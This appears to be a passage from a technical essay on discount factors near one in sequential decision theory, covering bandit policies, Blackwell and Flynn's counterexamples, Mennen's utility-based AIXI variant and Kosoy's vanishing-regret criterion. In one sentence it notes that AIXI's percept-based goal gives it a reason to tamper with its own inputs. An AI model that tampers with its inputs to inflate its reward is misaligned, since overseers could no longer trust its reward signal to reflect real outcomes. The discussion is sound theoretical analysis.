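In *Multi-Armed Bandits with Discount Factor Near One*, Kelly (1981) found the limiting policy for several arms that pay 1 or 0, all with unknown success rates. The agent pulls the arm with the fewest failures so far and breaks ties by choosing the one with the most successes. The theorem doesn't cover cases with a known arm, but this policy also fails to settle on the best arm. Suppose two arms have success rates of 0.9 and 0.5. The policy keeps their failure counts nearly equal, and a failure takes ten pulls on average from the better arm and two from the worse one. There are therefore about two failures in every twelve pulls, so the average reward is 0.83 instead of 0.9. With independent uniform beliefs about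 both rates, the policy's expected average reward is 0.59, compared with 0.67 for always pulling the better arm.

Blackwell's theorem does not rule any of this out, because it assumes finitely many states. The survey *The Gittins Index* (2025) notes that even one arm with a belief of this kind has infinitely many.

A good policy can exist even when the limiting policy is bad. With one known arm, the agent can pull the unknown arm at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and otherwise pull whichever arm looks better. Its estimate then converges to θ, so its average reward tends to the larger of θ and 0.9. The expected average is 0.905.

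### Why the value jumps at the limit

As γ rises, the optimal policies in these examples agree with the limiting policy for more and more steps, but this does not guarantee that their values converge. Two policies that act alike for the first n steps differ in normalised value by at most γ^n. This bound shrinks to zero as n grows if γ is fixed, but here γ rises too, so the bound can stay close to 1. In the delay environment with γ = 0.9999, the optimal and limiting policies both wait for the first 98 steps. Since γ^98 is still 0.99, almost all of the discount weight falls after they diverge. In the bandit problem, an agent with the same γ may pull a mediocre arm only ten times in a horizon of 6,931 steps.

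The limiting policy would be worth as much as the optimal policies in the limit if it agreed with them for the first n steps, with n growing faster than the horizon so that γ^n tended to zero. This requirement is not a problem in a finite process, because a Blackwell-optimal policy exists.

Xia and colleagues turn the idea into a general condition for average reward. They treat two stationary policies as close if the policies agree on a long initial list of states. The average reward is *continuous* if, whenever a sequence of policies converges to a limiting policy, their average rewards converge to that of the limiting policy. If the average reward is continuous and each state has finitely many actions, an optimal stationary policy exists, by much the same argument as for fixed schedules with a finite total.

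If moving to the next state in Puterman's process gives a reward of 1 instead of 0, the average reward becomes a continuous function of the policy. (Xia and colleagues write this as a cost of 0 for moving and 1/i for staying.) Two policies that agree on the first k states then have averages within 1/k of each other, and always moving on is optimal. In the original process, always moving on has an average of 0, but a policy that moves on from the first k states and then stays in a later one has an average of at least 1 − 1/k. As k grows, these policies converge to always moving on, but their averages approach 1 instead of 0.

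### Flynn's counterexample

A policy that is optimal for every γ close to one can still fail to maximize average reward. Flynn (1974), in *Averaging vs. Discounting in Dynamic Programming*, gives an example with countably many states, finitely many actions and bounded rewards.

A stream from the previous section gives another case of this kind. It pays 0 from each step k! to step 2k! − 1 and 1 at all other steps, and its normalised discounted value swings between ¾ and 1 as γ approaches one. Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang (2013), in *Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits*, prove that its average keeps moving between ½ and 1 as the number of steps grows. An agent chooses once between this stream and a reward of 0.6 at every step. For every γ close enough to one, the stream is worth more than 0.6, so choosing it is Blackwell-optimal. But the stream's average so far is only about ½ at the end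 of each long run of zeros, so the constant 0.6 is better if one judges a policy by the lowest level to which its average keeps returning.

The two verdicts differ because an average taken at the end of a run gives the zeros half of the weight, whereas exponential discounting never gives a single long run more than about a quarter of the weight. The cautious standard suits an agent whose supervisor might end the experiment at the worst moment. Under the survival interpretation of γ, the agent has no reason to expect the end at that moment, so the stream is the better choice. An agent that judges by the highest recurring level of the average also takes the stream, so the conflict depends on which limit one uses when the average does not converge.

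Such conflicts arise only in rather special processes. Flynn's *Conditions for the Equivalence of Optimality Criteria in Dynamic Programming* (1976) shows that, under fairly weak conditions, a policy that is optimal in Blackwell's sense also has the highest average reward, even with countably many states.

### A utility without jumps

One way to avoid a suboptimal limiting policy is to give the agent a goal whose value cannot jump at the limit. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, a post by Alex Mennen, describes such an agent, whose bounded utility depends on the program that generates its environment and on its infinite sequence of actions. AIXI's goal depends only on its percepts, which would give it a reason to tamper with its own inputs. Mennen's utility can also depend on events that the agent never observes.

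The agent has no lifetime and no discount weights. At each step, it takes the action with the highest supremum of expected utility over all policies that begin with that action. Without a further condition, this rule leads to endless delay in Mennen's example, which matches the earlier button environment. The utility of first taking a particular action at step n is 1 − 1/n. Waiting one more step always leaves the supremum at 1, so the agent never takes the action and gets a utility of 0.

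Mennen excludes this case by requiring that, in each environment, utility is continuous in the agent's actions, much as Wyeth and Hutter require for whole histories, so that actions far in the future make little difference. Under this condition the agent achieves the highest possible expected utility. The proof has two steps:

1. *The agent's policy is a limit of nearly optimal policies.* Taking the agent's chosen action at one history still leaves policies that come as close to the supremum as one likes. The same is true after fixing its action at a second history, a third, and so on. So for every n, some policy agrees with the agent at the first n histories and comes within 1/n of the supremum.
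2. *Expected utility does not jump at that limit.* In each environment the utilities of these policies converge, though perhaps very late. The environments in which they are still far from their limit after the nth policy have a total weight that tends to zero as n grows, because all the weights together add up to at most 1. Since utility is bounded, these environments make less and less difference.

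The agent's expected utility is therefore the limit of values that approach the supremum, so it equals the supremum. The proof does not require a single bound on the horizons of all environments, which can differ greatly.

No continuous utility can value a reward equally at every date, because later events must count for less and less. Average reward is even further from being continuous, because changing finitely many rewards never affects it. For any utility with this property, a stream that follows A for n steps and then switches to B has the same value as B. This stream approaches A as n grows, so if the utility is continuous, A and B must have the same value. Since A and B are arbitrary, the utility gives every stream the same value.

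### Keeping a nearly optimal policy

Mennen also suggests a rule for anyone who rejects the continuity condition. At step 1, the agent chooses a very small number ε and any policy whose expected utility is within ε of the supremum, then follows that policy forever. In the original delay environment with ε = 0.01, every plan to stop at step 100 or later qualifies. If the agent picks step 100, it receives 100/101, or about 0.99.

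An agent that chooses a nearly optimal plan must keep to it instead of choosing again at every step. Suppose that stopping at step k loses 1/(k+1) compared with the best possible value, and that the agent accepts any plan that loses less than 0.01. At step 100 it can stop, but it can also plan to stop at step 200, and at step 200 it can plan to stop at step 300. It can therefore wait forever, even though every plan it makes is within 0.01 of the best. If at step k it accepts only plans that lose less than 1/(k+1), it is certain to wait forever, because stopping immediately always loses exactly that much.

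Even if an agent keeps its first policy, the guarantee applies only on average over all possible histories. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, a policy within ε of the supremum may still act disastrously after a history whose probability is below ε. An agent that reaches such a history has good reason to reconsider its policy.

A compromise is to keep the current policy until its expected utility falls more than ε below the best available, and then switch to one within ε/2 of the best. In the delay environment, the plan to stop at step 100 never falls that far below the best, so the agent stops on time. Each switch raises expected utility by at least ε/2. Between switches, expected utility may rise or fall as the agent observes more, but on average it stays the same. Since utility cannot exceed 1, the expected number of switches is at most 2/ε, so the agent can't keep switching forever.

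None of these rules determines which nearly optimal policy the agent should choose. Stopping at step 100 and stopping at step one billion both qualify, and choosing between them is as arbitrary as choosing a finite horizon.

### One policy for each discount factor

Vanessa Kosoy's approach evaluates a family of policies, one for each γ, instead of a single limiting policy. For a given γ, the regret in an environment is the highest normalised discounted value that any policy could achieve minus the value that the family's policy for that γ achieves. The family has *vanishing regret* for a class of environments if its regret in every environment in the class tends to zero as γ approaches one.

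The standard is easy to meet in a known environment, because the family can contain the optimal policy for each γ. In the delay environment, such a family has zero regret for every γ, although its policies approach one that earns nothing. The standard is harder to meet when the same family has to do well in many environments, such as for every θ in the bandit problem with one known arm.

The agent can achieve this by pulling the unknown arm L times and then committing to whichever arm looks better. Russo uses policies of this form in his proof, with L proportional to the square of ln(1/(1−γ)). If the constant of proportionality is 1, L is 22 for γ = 0.99, and exploration takes up 20% of the discount weight. For γ = 0.9999, L rises to 85, but exploration takes up only 0.8%. As γ approaches one, this share tends to zero and the agent's estimate of θ becomes more accurate, so regret vanishes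 whatever θ is.

If some family of policies has vanishing regret in every environment on a list, then the Bayes-optimal policies for a mixture of those environments also have vanishing regret in each of them, by the same averaging argument as for ergodic processes. An agent built like AIXI would therefore have vanishing regret if its mixture contained only environments in which some family could achieve it.

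The family does not settle which γ to use, so the designer still has to choose one before the agent starts.

Irreversible mistakes make vanishing regret impossible. In the earlier example of two unmarked doors, one door leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0. If the policy for some γ chooses the left door with probability p, its regret is 1 − p when the rewards are on the left and p when they are on the right. For every γ, at least one of these is ½ or more. A more patient agent loses less by exploring for 85 steps, but patience doesn't help if the first exploratory step can't be undone. The class of all computable environments contains both arrangements of the doors, so no family of policies has vanishing regret in all of them.

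The standard therefore suits classes in which the agent can undo its mistakes and the reward lost in doing so becomes negligible as γ approaches one. It can also work with traps if the agent can safely learn about them first, for instance by asking an adviser who knows what is behind each door.
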